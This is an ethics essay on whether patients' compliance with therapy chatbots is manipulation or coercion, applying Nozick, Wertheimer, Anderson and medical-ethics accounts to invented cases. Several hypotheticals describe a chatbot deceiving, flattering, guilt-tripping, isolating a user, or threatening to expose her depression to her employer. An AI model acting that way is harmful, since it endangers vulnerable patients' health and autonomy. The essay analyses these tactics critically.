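# Compliance with Therapy Chatbots: Is It Coercion or Manipulation?

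## How the question arose and what its terms mean

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that converses with people who want help with their mental health. Some developers build chatbots for this purpose, but many people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for it. In either case, patients may follow the program's advice, and ethicists disagree about whether its influence on them is coercive or manipulative. Some worry that patients comply more readily with a machine than with a person, and that this makes the machine's influence manipulative or even coercive. Others doubt that a program can coerce anyone when it has no means of carrying out a threat, or that influence is manipulative when the patient knows it comes from a machine.

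### Therapy chatbots and the people who use them

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) distinguishes general-purpose chatbots from "wellness apps", which developers make for stress or emotional well-being. Its examples are Woebot, whose makers said it followed fixed rules, and Sonia, which generates each reply. Wellness apps make no medical claims, so regulators do not treat them as medical devices. General-purpose chatbots do not claim to address mental health, yet the association lists emotional support among their most common uses in 2025.

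The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, described the technology in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. Modern chatbots, whether general-purpose or built for therapy, run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns of human language from vast amounts of text. Developers say they train the purpose-built ones on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. Both kinds can give confident answers that are wrong or that miss a person's circumstances. General-purpose chatbots also tend to agree with users and flatter them, and no single setting turns this off.

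As of that month, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, and Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted seven states that had banned AI therapy chatbots. Even so, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the GAO. The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 30% among those without health insurance.

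Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) reported in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, while 17% think the reverse and a third are unsure. But in the KFF poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable information on the subject, compared with 16% of people who had not. Although the poll cannot show whether trust leads people to chatbots or grows with use, most people who ask for this kind of advice are at least inclined to believe the answer.

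### Three open questions

The questions about coercion and manipulation come from *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025), a scoping review by a group of psychiatrists and philosophers in Amsterdam. A scoping review maps what a body of writing discusses without judging who is right. In September 2024, the group searched seven databases for articles on the ethics of AI programs that converse with people in the role of a therapist. They also followed up the references, ended with 101 articles, and sorted the concerns into ten themes.

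Privacy was the most common concern, raised in 62 articles, followed by safety with 52. Autonomy came last, with only 12 articles, four of which mentioned it in passing. This count slightly understates the interest, because the reviewers put privacy and deception under separate headings, the latter (24 articles) also covering the tendency to see human qualities in machines. Even so, they found little on how chatbots might sway a patient's decisions, and the concerns varied. Some authors feared that a chatbot would recommend treatments based on values it had assumed the patient held. Others feared that companies would use a chatbot's authority to sell things, or would let patients overestimate how much therapy it can give.

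Amelia Fiske, Peter Henningsen and Alena Buyx wrote that people are sometimes more compliant with robots than with humans, and that this raises the prospect of manipulation and coercion. When Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues return to this concern in their discussion, they extend it from robots to conversational AI in general. That is a bigger step than it looks, because a robot has a body and shares a room with the patient, while most chatbots are text on a screen.

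The reviewers called for further study of whether the human-like features of chatbots are deceptive, manipulative or coercive, without endorsing the worry that they are.

1. Are chatbots really manipulative or coercive if patients know what they are talking to?
2. Can a chatbot coerce at all, given that it cannot straightforwardly carry out threats or coercive offers?
3. Do these worries differ from the ones that arise when the therapist is human?

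In the second question, a coercive offer is a proposal that looks like a benefit but leaves the person no real choice, such as help that a desperate person can get only on the helper's terms. Philosophers disagree about whether any offer can be coercive. The word "straightforwardly" allows for exceptions, because a program that can do little by itself may be connected to people or systems that can do more.

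The first two questions depend largely on what manipulation and coercion are, so surveying patients would not be enough to answer them. The third requires a comparison, but there was little evidence on which to base one. Only about a tenth of the 101 articles used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews, and the reviewers singled out patients' experiences as underexplored.

### Compliance, autonomy and three kinds of influence

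Compliance means doing what another party asks or advises, for whatever reason, so it covers both a patient who follows sound advice after thinking it over and one who gives in out of fear. Autonomy is a person's ability to decide and act on their own values and beliefs. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin to describe it as shaping one's own life in ways one finds valuable, rather than living mindlessly or by someone else's agenda. Compliance can be compatible with autonomy, since people who take a good doctor's advice are usually acting on their own values, such as staying well.

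Medical ethicists commonly divide influence into persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed this division in 1986, and Beauchamp and James Childress use it in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook in the field.

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving them reasons they can weigh. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) quotes the textbook's definition, in which the person comes to believe something "through the merit of reasons another person advances".

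Coercion, at the other end, is getting someone to act by force or by a credible threat of serious harm. A threat is credible if its target believes it, even if no one could carry it out. *Blurred lines* (Hertzberg, Heggestad and Magelssen, 2023), a study of home care in Norway, gives Beauchamp and Childress's definition, which adds that the person must make the threat intentionally. This condition is easy to overlook when both parties are human, but it is hard to apply to a computer program, which may not have intentions.

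Manipulation lies between reasoned persuasion and coercion, and is by far the hardest of the three to define. It is influence that works in a faulty or hidden way. Lying to a patient is a clear example, as is withholding information so that only one choice looks sensible. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article on how doctors influence patients, points out that *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* also counts the framing of information and even a particular tone of voice as manipulation.

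Blumenthal-Barby objects that the category of manipulation has grown too wide to be useful. Faden, Beauchamp and King included incentives and offers in it, so that a professor who gives extra credit for attending a lecture is manipulating her students, as is a husband who flatters his wife after a bad day. Few people would use the word that way. Jacobs reserves "manipulation" for hidden influence, which keeps people from noticing what is moving them. The choice of definition matters for the first of the open questions, because a chatbot can manipulate a patient who sees exactly how it is working on her under the broader definition but not under Jacobs's.

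The three labels carry a rough moral ranking. According to Blumenthal-Barby, medical ethicists usually hold that persuasion is always permissible and that coercion is permissible only in rare cases, such as imminent danger to the patient or others. They are suspicious of manipulation but have no settled view of it. She argues that ethicists rely too heavily on the labels. To judge whether influence damages someone's autonomy, she would ask whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person is aware of it and of how it works, and how the person feels, or would feel, about being influenced in that way. For example, a patient might well approve of a reminder that plays on her emotions to get her out of bed, but she might be furious to learn that a program had used her loneliness to sell her a subscription.

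### A patient who stops her medication

Nora, an invented patient, is thirty-four and has taken an antidepressant for two years. She feels well, dislikes the side effects, and cannot see her doctor for another six weeks. One evening she explains this to a general-purpose chatbot, knowing that it is a machine, and asks whether she should stop taking the tablets. The chatbot advises her to stop. She stops the next morning and does not tell her doctor.

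Her situation is plausible. In the KFF poll, 10% of all US adults said they had used AI in the past year to understand or compare treatment options for their mental health. Of those who had used it for any mental health information, only 42% went on to see a mental health professional.

Nora complied with the chatbot's advice, which means only that she did what it recommended. Very different conversations could have led to that. She may have made up her mind before the conversation began. Since chatbots tend to reinforce the views users bring to them, the advice could have been her own opinion repeated back to her, in which case it may have changed nothing, or changed only how confident she felt.

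Suppose instead that the reply did make the difference. It might have set out the benefits and risks of stopping and left the decision to Nora, or it might also have recommended stopping and given its reasons. *Paternalistic persuasion* describes a scale, devised by Oxman and colleagues for public health communication, that treats informing and recommending as milder steps than persuading. If the reasons were honest and Nora weighed them, informing, recommending or persuading her would not be manipulation, though the advice might still be bad, as a well-meaning doctor's can be.

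The case can be varied so that the chatbot's reply changes but Nora still leaves her tablets in the drawer. In one version, the chatbot leaves out the risk of relapse, invents a study, or writes that a person as strong as Nora does not need pills. The standard account classes withholding, deceiving and flattering as manipulation. In another version, the chatbot warns Nora that something terrible will happen to her unless she stops taking the tablets, and she believes it. That conversation has the outward form of coercion, whether or not a program can really coerce.

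In care by humans, too, the outcome does not show how it was obtained. Hertzberg and colleagues followed Norwegian home-care workers who spent much of their time getting reluctant patients to accept help. One worker got a woman to shower every week by setting her hair afterwards. Another told a patient who refused to eat that she would stay until he did. Staff also described taking a man to a nursing home by telling him they were going to a café. Staff could log each of these cases as the patient accepting care.

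The researchers hesitate to call even the café story full manipulation, because the staff were acting for the patient's good. That is hard to reconcile with their definitions, since they give lying as an example of manipulation. A kind motive affects whether the lie was excusable, not what sort of influence it was. A developer who wants the best for Nora could still build a chatbot that manipulates her.

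The same decision can result from coercion or persuasion. *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare* gives the example of a woman who chooses breast reconstruction, as her partner wants. If she chooses it because he threatens to leave her otherwise, he has coerced her. If he reminds her how much her appearance means to her, and she agrees, he has persuaded her. One difference is resistibility, meaning how well a given person could have withstood a given influence. She could have heard his reasons and said no with little consequence, whereas refusing after the threat might have ended the relationship.

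Blumenthal-Barby observes that resistibility misses some cases. When someone conceals an option, the other person doesn't know there is anything to resist. If the chatbot had not mentioned tapering the dose slowly under a doctor's care, Nora might have felt entirely free while choosing from a list that someone or something had shortened.

The same caution applies to statistics. If researchers found that patients follow a chatbot's advice more often than a therapist's, the difference might come from clearer explanations, from the program being available at midnight when the urge to act is strongest, or from flattery or fear. A compliance rate combines the effects of all of these. Someone judging what kind of influence affected Nora would need the wording of the reply and some idea of whether it was true and complete. They would also need to know what she took the program to be, how easily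 she could have ignored it, and whether she would have stopped the tablets anyway.

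## The view that greater compliance endangers patients' autonomy

The worry about compliance comes from a few lines in *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* (Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx, 2019). The article examines the ethics of "embodied" AI in mental health care, meaning programs that patients interact with through a robot's body or a presence on a screen. It includes therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Tess in this category. The remark about compliance with robots appears in a passage on vulnerable patients and cites a review. Whether the review supports the remark is a separate question, and the discussion here assumes that it does.

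They thought greater compliance might help patients with autism, or people who need to make difficult changes in their behaviour. But it could also lead patients to do things that they should not do, or "that they have not fully thought through". They suggested this might happen because the device is new to the patient, or because the patient has no companions with whom to discuss alternatives.

Both reasons are plausible. Most adults have some idea how far to discount advice from a doctor, a salesman or a brother-in-law, because they have seen such advice turn out well or badly. They have no such experience with a new kind of adviser. Novelty has probably mattered less since 2019, as chatbots have become familiar, but isolation persists. It fits the case of Nora, who was alone when she asked the chatbot about her antidepressant. The chatbot did nothing to keep her from phoning her sister,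 who might have asked how she felt the last time she missed a few doses, but Nora heard no advice except the chatbot's.

Fiske and colleagues add that patients may be vulnerable with a robot because they want company or to feel cared for. They write about coercion as well as manipulation, but neither novelty nor loneliness involves the threat that coercion requires. Their concern makes more sense as a general concern about autonomy, that a patient may act before she has used her own judgement.

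### Authority, attachment and vulnerability

A company could profit from patients' readiness to comply. Vilaza and McCashin (2021), in *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?*, considered chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy without a human therapist. They argue that good conversations build trust, which can grow into a one-sided attachment, and that the user may then become dependent and easier to manipulate. A chatbot could abuse its authority as the "therapist", for instance by enticing users to buy products or services. They present this as a possibility rather than something that had happened, but they point out that rules against manipulation are weaker in digital care than in ordinary psychotherapy.

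Some of that authority may come from advertising. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) examines how companies market mental health apps. The advertisements mention researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and close collaboration with therapists, but the companies label the apps as non-therapeutic. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon think this takes advantage of people's trust in health care and encourages a "therapeutic misconception", in which users overestimate how much therapy a chatbot can give them. They worry most about people who have no other care. These people may follow a chatbot's advice because they respect therapists, even though the chatbot is not one.

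Jacobs makes a related argument about persuasive technology, which designers build to change people's attitudes or behaviour. She leaves out products that work against the user's interests, so her argument doesn't cover Vilaza and McCashin's salesman. She worries that technology can harm vulnerable people even when everyone means well. She uses a classification by Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, in which some vulnerability comes from having a human body and emotions, and some comes from a person's circumstances. They call vulnerability "pathogenic" when an attempt to help creates it or makes it worse.

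In one of Jacobs's invented cases, Miriam is 88 and lives alone. Her pill bottle flashes when a dose is due and can send reports to her family and carers if she agrees. Because she depends on these people, she may not feel able to refuse, and they may use the reports to decide that she belongs in a nursing home. Judged only by compliance, the bottle is a success, because Miriam takes her tablets more reliably, but she has less say over her life.

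Another invented user, Elisa, has an eating disorder and uses a calorie-counting app that rewards her for meeting her targets. The app is a problem partly because it serves goals she has set herself. Jacobs requires persuasive technology to serve the user's own goals, leave her options open, and make her aware of how it is influencing her. Elisa's case suggests that the first requirement should be applied with care, because an illness can shape what a person wants.

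Jacobs argues that dependent users may find it hard to close a program even if they dislike its influence. Someone recovering from burnout might delay her return to work by quitting, and an employee might have to repay her employer for the program. A computer is also more persistent than a person because it never gets tired or discouraged, whereas a relative will usually drop the subject after hearing "no" four times.

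### When influence becomes control

These concerns make it plausible that some patients are easily led, but they do not explain when being easily led amounts to losing one's autonomy. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) come closest to explaining this in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, where they hold that how far an influence controls someone depends largely on how far that person can resist it.

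Under their theory of consent, compliance alone is not enough for autonomy. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of the same book, they require a patient to understand what she is agreeing to, to be substantially free from control by others, and to authorise the treatment intentionally. They imagine a patient called John who complies with a plan without authorising it, because the doctor has ordered it, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment. A patient who defers to a chatbot because she thinks of it as her therapist may be in a similar position. The parallel is imperfect, since Nora put the tablets in the drawer herself and gave nobody permission to treat her, but freedom from control matters in both cases.

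The legal scholar Bloche (1996) explains the test of resistibility in *Beyond Autonomy*. Faden and Beauchamp count a threat as coercion only if it is irresistible. Manipulation can take away autonomy without being irresistible. It is enough that the person cannot "reasonably easily" resist it. The test is subjective, so the same influence can control one person and not another. A patient with nobody else to talk to might find a chatbot's pleading message overwhelming, while another patient might easily delete it.

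For policy purposes, Faden and Beauchamp suggest using evidence about "how most people would respond", though they do not say how to measure an individual's power to resist. This suggestion seems to connect compliance rates with autonomy, because if most people give way to an influence, a policymaker may presume that it was hard to resist.

But Faden and Beauchamp also hold that only a purposeful agent can control someone, so even desperate circumstances cannot. Bloche illustrates why with a cancer patient whose doctor tells her, accurately, that only a disfiguring operation can improve her chances. If the cancer counted as coercing her, hardly any seriously ill patient could consent to anything. By the same reasoning, loneliness and novelty do not control Nora. Someone would have to exploit them to control her, as a company might, and it is disputed whether a program could do so on its own.

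Faden and Beauchamp also make an exception for welcome offers. Someone who accepts an offer she was glad to receive acts autonomously, even if she could hardly have turned it down. They contrast her with a poor mother of five who is horrified by an offer of $25 a day to take part in painful research and wishes nobody had made it, but accepts. Such an unwelcome offer can deprive her of autonomy if she cannot reasonably easily resist it. If advice works the same way, its effect on a patient's autonomy depends largely on whether she welcomed it. Nora disliked her side effects and may have been delighted to hear that she could stop.

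### The argument and its gap

With the help of this account, the case against greater compliance can take the following form:

1. Patients follow a chatbot's advice more often than they follow the same advice from a human therapist.
2. If patients follow one adviser more often than another, they find that adviser's influence harder to resist.
3. The harder an influence is to resist, the more it controls the person.
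4. The more an influence controls a person's decision, the less autonomous the decision is.
5. So patients who follow a chatbot's advice generally decide less autonomously than those who follow a therapist's.

The fourth premise is close to what Faden and Beauchamp mean by autonomy, and the third is their test of resistibility. The argument fails at the second. A compliance rate measures only what patients did, so it can't show whether they could have resisted, which depends on what would have happened if they had wanted to refuse. If a stranger by the road warns that the bridge ahead has collapsed, every driver may turn back because the warning is a good reason to, although any of them could have driven on. High compliance with a chatbot could likewise come from good advice, clearly explained. Faden and Beauchamp regard influence by reasons as persuasion, which they consider noncontrolling.

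Their suggestion about how most people would respond was about threats, and it does not show that advice is hard to resist whenever most patients follow it. Hardly anyone wants to hand over a wallet, so if most people do it when threatened, the threat was probably hard to resist. But many patients may already have been inclined to follow the advice, or been glad that someone suggested it.

A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the first premise compares the same advice from two sources, so patients cannot be following the chatbot more often because its advice is better. This rules out the simplest innocent explanation, but it does not show whether something about the chatbot made patients give in or something about seeing a therapist had kept them from following advice they agreed with.

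### Fifty patients and seventy

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients who drink more than they would like. It assigns 100 at random to a therapist and 100 to a chatbot. Both advise their patients to write down every drink for a month and show the record to their family doctor. Fifty of the therapist's patients and seventy of the chatbot's do so. A gap of that size would rarely arise by chance in groups this large, so the clinic can reasonably conclude that the source of the advice affected whether patients followed it, but it still does not know why.

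The extra twenty may have followed the advice because they felt less ashamed with the chatbot. Perhaps some of the therapist's patients agreed with the advice but could not bring themselves to discuss how much they drank, and so never got started. Fiske and colleagues list reduced embarrassment among the benefits of non-human therapists, particularly when patients have to admit that they have not followed a treatment plan. If so, the chatbot increased the autonomy of twenty people by helping them do something they already wanted to do, and the clinic should worry about the therapist's lower figure rather than the chatbot's higher one.

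The chatbot's patients may instead have been less suspicious. Some patients might have suspected that the therapist wanted to prolong their treatment for the fees, but had no such doubts about the chatbot. Whether this lack of suspicion threatens their autonomy depends on whether the doubts were justified. If the therapist was honest, the chatbot's patients avoided a mistake. But if the chatbot's maker also sells a costly recovery programme, they were trusting an adviser they had reason to question. They may have kept a drink diary without being manipulated, and it may do them good, but they would be just as unguarded when the chatbot recommended the programme.

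The twenty may instead have believed that a doctor was reading their messages, a mistake that Fiske and colleagues warn about. They could easily have ignored the advice, so a test of resistibility would not detect a problem. Blumenthal-Barby objects to resistibility for this kind of reason, because it misses influences people do not notice. Faden and Beauchamp's second test, whether manipulation interferes with a person's understanding, does detect the problem. The company manipulated these patients if it planted the false belief. If they formed the belief on their own, nobody manipulated them, but they still acted on a misunderstanding that the company ought to correct.

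Finally, the chatbot may have pressured the patients. Suppose it told them every evening that it had been counting on them and felt let down, until they gave in. The second premise would then be true, because these patients wanted to refuse and found it hard. The extent of the damage to their autonomy would depend on the patient as well as the message. A patient with friends and a regular doctor could probably have muted the program, but one who had no other company that week might have been afraid of losing the chatbot.

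In practice, the explanations would probably be mixed. If nine of the twenty were less ashamed, five less suspicious, four misled and two pressured, the clinic would have clear reason to worry about the six who were misled or pressured, but it could not detect them from the figure of seventy. The gap of twenty also doesn't show how many people the chatbot affected. It might have persuaded thirty who would have ignored the therapist and put off ten who would have listened to her. The therapist's fifty did not necessarily choose freely either, since some may have kept the diary because they dreaded disappointing her. Even if both groups had complied at the same rate, the chatbot could have been pressuring its patients.

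### What compliance needs to be combined with

Before treating higher compliance as evidence of wrongful influence, the clinic would need to find out why the extra patients complied. Asking them might reveal shame, suspicion or a belief that a doctor was reading their messages. But people cannot report an influence they never noticed, so the clinic would also have to test changes to the chatbot. It might tell one group that no doctor reads the messages and stop sending evening messages to another. If compliance fell from seventy to fifty only in the second group, pressure would be the likely explanation.

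The clinic could also test whether patients follow bad advice by having the chatbot recommend something harmless but obviously pointless. If 70% of patients follow the chatbot's good advice and 10% follow the pointless advice, they are still judging what it tells them. If 65% follow the pointless advice, the quality of the advice has little effect on whether they comply. That result would support the worry much better than the original comparison, although it would not distinguish patients who felt pressured from those who trusted the chatbot too much.

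Bloche doubts that evidence of this kind can settle whether an influence was resistible. Whether a person who gave in could have held out is a question about something that never happened, and he thinks the answer reflects a moral view about whether she should have held out. *The concept of voluntary consent*, a later article co-written by Beauchamp, takes the opposite view. It calls an action voluntary if it is intentional and substantially free from controlling influences, and denies that this account is value-laden. Bloche seems right that where to draw the line depends on a moral view. People who think Nora should have had a doctor to call will excuse her more readily than people who think she should have waited six weeks. An experiment can still show that more patients give in to one version of a chatbot than to another, and that they do so because refusing has become harder, but it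 cannot show how much pressure is too much.

Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, raises a different difficulty, that consent can be valid even when the patient could not resist the influence behind it. He adapts a real case in which a woman with early cervical cancer refuses surgery, partly because racial prejudice keeps her from believing her Black doctor. In his version, the doctor sends a white nurse from her religious community, whose word she never doubts, to tell her only that she should take the evidence seriously. The patient does so, weighs it for herself and consents. She could not have resisted the nurse's influence and did not know that the doctor had arranged it, yet Kiener argues that her consent is voluntary because the medical facts finally persuade her. She makes her own decision, though some readers may dislike the use of one prejudice to overcome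 another.

Kiener's other case supports the opposite conclusion. Alan says publicly that people have a duty to volunteer for medical research but has never volunteered himself. An investigator who resents this surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial, and Alan agrees. Alan understands exactly what is happening and could refuse without unusual effort, but Kiener still uses the case to question whether his consent is voluntary. If Kiener's doubt is justified, showing that patients could easily have ignored a chatbot would not be enough to establish that they complied voluntarily.

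An influence that controls someone may still not be wrong, as Faden herself told Bloche in a letter about coercive policies. Blumenthal-Barby would also consider the relationship between the two parties, including what the person being influenced could reasonably expect and what the other party owed them. A therapist owes a patient things that a shopkeeper does not owe a customer. If a chatbot marketed as a therapist recommended its maker's vitamin pills, most patients could easily say no, and perhaps only five in a hundred would buy them. The company would still be abusing the trust that people place in a therapist, and the low compliance rate would not excuse it.

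## The view that a chatbot cannot coerce because it cannot carry out threats

Patients might follow a chatbot's advice very often even if it has never threatened them, and most philosophers think that coercion requires a threat or force. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains that a charge of coercion is serious because a patient's consent to treatment is invalid if someone coerced her into giving it.

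Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues asked whether a chatbot can coerce, given that it cannot straightforwardly carry out threats. The argument that it cannot is that coercion requires a threat, a threat requires the power to do harm, and a chatbot lacks that power because it only produces text. Philosophers mostly accept that coercion requires a threat, but they disagree about whether a threat requires real power to do harm. The claim that chatbots lack this power is empirical, and it has become less true since the reviewers searched the literature in 2024.

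Suppose Nora has told the chatbot where she works and that nobody there knows about her depression. The chatbot writes that it will tell her employer about it unless she stops taking her antidepressant. She believes the threat and stops, although the chatbot can only send messages to her.

### Why a bluff can coerce

Most recent discussion of coercion starts from an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his account to six conditions, which he intended to be both necessary and sufficient. In Nora's case, the chatbot coerces her if and only if:

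1. The chatbot aims to keep her from taking her tablets.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. According to the claim, if she takes the tablets, the chatbot will bring about something that makes taking them less desirable to her than not taking them.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not take the tablets.
6. Part of her reason is to make it less likely that the chatbot will do what it announced.

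The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explain that the conditions also cover getting someone to do something, so it would make no difference if the chatbot had demanded that she double her dose.

None of these conditions requires the chatbot to be able to contact Nora's employer. She only has to believe that it can and will. A robber with a toy pistol coerces a cashier who thinks the pistol is real, and a chatbot without email can coerce Nora in the same way. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, explains that a successful bluff therefore coerces people without making them unfree, an odd consequence that Nozick accepted. Nora could have kept taking her tablets without her employer hearing anything.

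If Nozick is right, the argument fails because coercing someone requires the power to make her expect harm, not the power to harm her, and text is enough to create that expectation. A chatbot may have more trouble meeting Nozick's first condition, that the coercer aims to influence what she does, because philosophers dispute whether a program can aim at anything. But that doubt has nothing to do with power, since it would apply equally to a program that could carry out its threats.

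Nozick's account does exclude some messages that look like threats. In the handout's example, someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. The listener notices a loose rock overhead, takes the words as a warning about it and stops. He stopped out of caution, and nobody coerced him. A message that something terrible will happen to Nora unless she stops her tablets is also ambiguous. If it refers to liver damage, the chatbot has warned her, or lied to her if it made the damage up. It has threatened her only if it means that it will bring about the terrible thing or have someone else do so.

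A bluff and a false warning would make Nora equally afraid, but the philosopher Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, compares the difference between them to the difference between robbery and fraud. Someone who falsely but credibly tells you that he is going to attack you may well have committed assault, even though no attack is coming, whereas he may not have committed any crime against you if he falsely says that a third person plans to attack you.

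Whether Nora was coerced also depends on why she stopped taking her tablets. In another of the handout's examples, a man understands a threat but is too tired to care about it, and obeys only because he realises how upset the other person will be if he doesn't. By Nozick's conditions he was not coerced, since he did not act to avoid what the other person threatened. Users who are fond of a chatbot may sometimes obey it for a similar reason. If Nora knew that the chatbot could not reach her employer but stopped her tablets because it seemed so worried, she would have given in to emotional pressure and would not have been coerced, even though the message contained a threat.

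### Threats, offers and baselines

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) sets a stricter standard, with two tests that both involve moral judgement. First, one person must threaten another, which means indicating that he will leave her worse off than she ought to be if she refuses his proposal, often by violating her rights. Second, the threat must leave her no reasonable choice except to give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a threatened beating, which might make signing a contract someone's only reasonable choice but would hardly do the same for committing murder.

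A bluff can pass these tests, because the first test concerns what the chatbot indicated it would do. Nora can reasonably expect a program she confided in not to pass her diagnosis to her employer, so the message is a threat. It is harder to tell whether she had a reasonable alternative. If her employer is sympathetic and she would become seriously ill without the tablets, she should probably have refused. If she would lose her job over the diagnosis and could safely miss a few doses while she got advice, giving in for those few days looks much more reasonable.

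"Worse off than she ought to be" implies a baseline, a situation to compare the proposal with. Philosophers need one to tell threats from offers, because the two have the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The robber is making a threat because people can normally keep their wallets without being harmed, and he proposes to make his victim worse off than that. A travel agent who won't provide a holiday until the customer pays is only making an offer, since people who pay nothing don't normally get a holiday.

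Now suppose that the chatbot does not mention Nora's employer but writes that it will never talk to her again unless she stops taking her tablets. It can stop talking to her without any access to the outside world. If silence harms Nora, even a text-only chatbot has some power to harm her. Silence would certainly leave her worse off than the nightly conversations she has come to expect, but it might not leave her worse off than she would be if the company gave her only what it owes her.

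Nozick discussed a similar case in which a drug dealer who has regularly supplied a customer now refuses to sell to him unless he beats someone up. Nozick considered this a threat, but said it would be only an offer if the two had no such history. The handout questions whether a history of sales makes this difference. A shop that has sold bread at one price for a year and then raises it sharply has made its customers a bad offer, perhaps an unfair one, but it hasn't threatened them. The same seems true of a company that raises the price of its chatbot, however much its users rely on it.

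What people have come to expect is not always the right baseline. In another of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him today's beating if he performs some task. Refusing would leave the slave no worse off than usual, but he is still acting under a threat, because nobody should be beating him. When the usual course of events differs from the morally proper one, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal would prefer. Michael Gorr would let the recipient's preferences decide every case, but then a power company would be coercing its customers whenever it threatened to cut off those who did not pay, since they would prefer free electricity. Nora's wish to keep talking to the chatbot therefore can't settle whether it threatened her.

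Under Wertheimer's tests, much depends on who provides the chatbot. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot to the public probably has no duty to keep Nora company, and she could open a competitor's chatbot within a minute. But if her clinic had given her the chatbot as part of her treatment, she might have a right to keep using it whether or not she stops taking a drug her doctor prescribed.

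Hertzberg and colleagues describe a case of this kind among humans. Elliot, a home-care patient, lived in a dirty flat with no hot water, bath or toilet, and did not want anyone to clean it. The staff struggled to keep his wounds clean, and eventually told him they would stop caring for him unless he accepted help with the housekeeping. If Elliot had a right to care whatever the state of his flat, this was a threat. If nobody could be expected to dress wounds in those conditions, the staff were telling him the terms on which they could help. They had his health in mind either way, but that doesn't settle whether they were threatening him.

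A chatbot could also refuse to discuss one subject. Nozick imagines someone saying, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The other person stops talking because there is no longer any point, but he would have been no worse off if he had carried on. Nozick therefore denies that this is coercion. Likewise, a chatbot that stops replying whenever Nora asks about her tablets makes asking pointless, but she loses nothing by trying. Many safety rules for chatbots work like this, and it would be strange to call them coercive.

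### Offers that a lonely person cannot refuse

Some readers will feel this is too easy on the chatbot, especially if the user has nobody else to talk to. Joel Feinberg's account fits that reaction better. He measures coercion largely by how much pressure the threatened person feels, so losing a chatbot could count for a great deal if the user dreaded it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two awkward results of this account. The threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone who was terrified of being patted, and an extremely tempting offer could be as coercive as a threat.

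David Zimmerman thinks that some offers coerce, though most theorists deny it. He imagines a destitute person on an island whose only prospect is a job that barely keeps him alive. The job improves his situation, so it looks like an offer. But if the employer has kept him on the island by preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because he compares the worker's situation with what it would have been if the employer had not interfered.

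A chatbot might do something similar by persuading Nora over several months to stop seeing her friends, then offering to keep her company every night if she gives up her tablets. Zimmerman would compare this with the life she would have had if the chatbot had left her friendships alone. The comparison with the island is imperfect, because unlike the worker, who cannot swim home, Nora could still phone her friends. The encyclopedia suggests that the dispute about offers may be largely verbal, since the employer's interference with the boats is what coerces the worker. Isolating Nora was likewise the worst thing the chatbot did, and it would have been wrong even if no offer had followed.

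In Joan McGregor's view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of two facts: the weaker party has nowhere else to turn, and the stronger can influence whether she suffers some serious evil, such as the loss of her life or health. McGregor does not think it matters how the weaker party became dependent. Her account could cover a company that runs the only crisis service available to someone at three in the morning and makes its help conditional on buying a subscription. Most chatbots don't fit the account, because they have competitors and do not control whether anyone falls ill.

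A chatbot could also threaten to harm itself, for example by writing that it will have itself deleted if its user leaves. The revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephen White's view that such threats are wrong among humans because they make the other person responsible for preventing the harm. This burden is unfair even if the person making the threat has every right to carry it out. A user who believes that the chatbot can die might feel this burden, but a user who merely feels guilty about closing the window has not necessarily been threatened.

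### The case for requiring real power

The argument that chatbots cannot coerce is strongest on the account in Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010). Anderson thinks Nozick and his successors focused too much on how a threat feels to its victim. Their model of a threat fits many everyday statements, such as a teacher's promise to mark down late homework or a friend's refusal to come to a party if a certain person is invited. On Anderson's account, a coercer uses, or threatens to use, the power to stop another person from acting in a wide range of ways. His central examples are imprisonment, violence and threats by people who can carry them out, but he also includes withholding food, shelter or money from someone who has no other source.

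A text-only chatbot can't carry out threats. It can't lock Nora in, take her money or stop her from closing the laptop and going to work. If coercion always required coercers to have the power they claimed to have, no text-only chatbot could coerce anyone.

Anderson does not require a coercer to be able to carry out the threat, because he agrees that a credible bluff can coerce. A bluffer is believable because he resembles people who have carried out similar threats. A robber with a toy pistol, for example, relies on the reputation of robbers with real ones. Anderson calls the bluffer a kind of free rider, who benefits from the power that others have demonstrated without having any himself. If robbers had only ever used toy pistols, people would eventually stop handing over their wallets.

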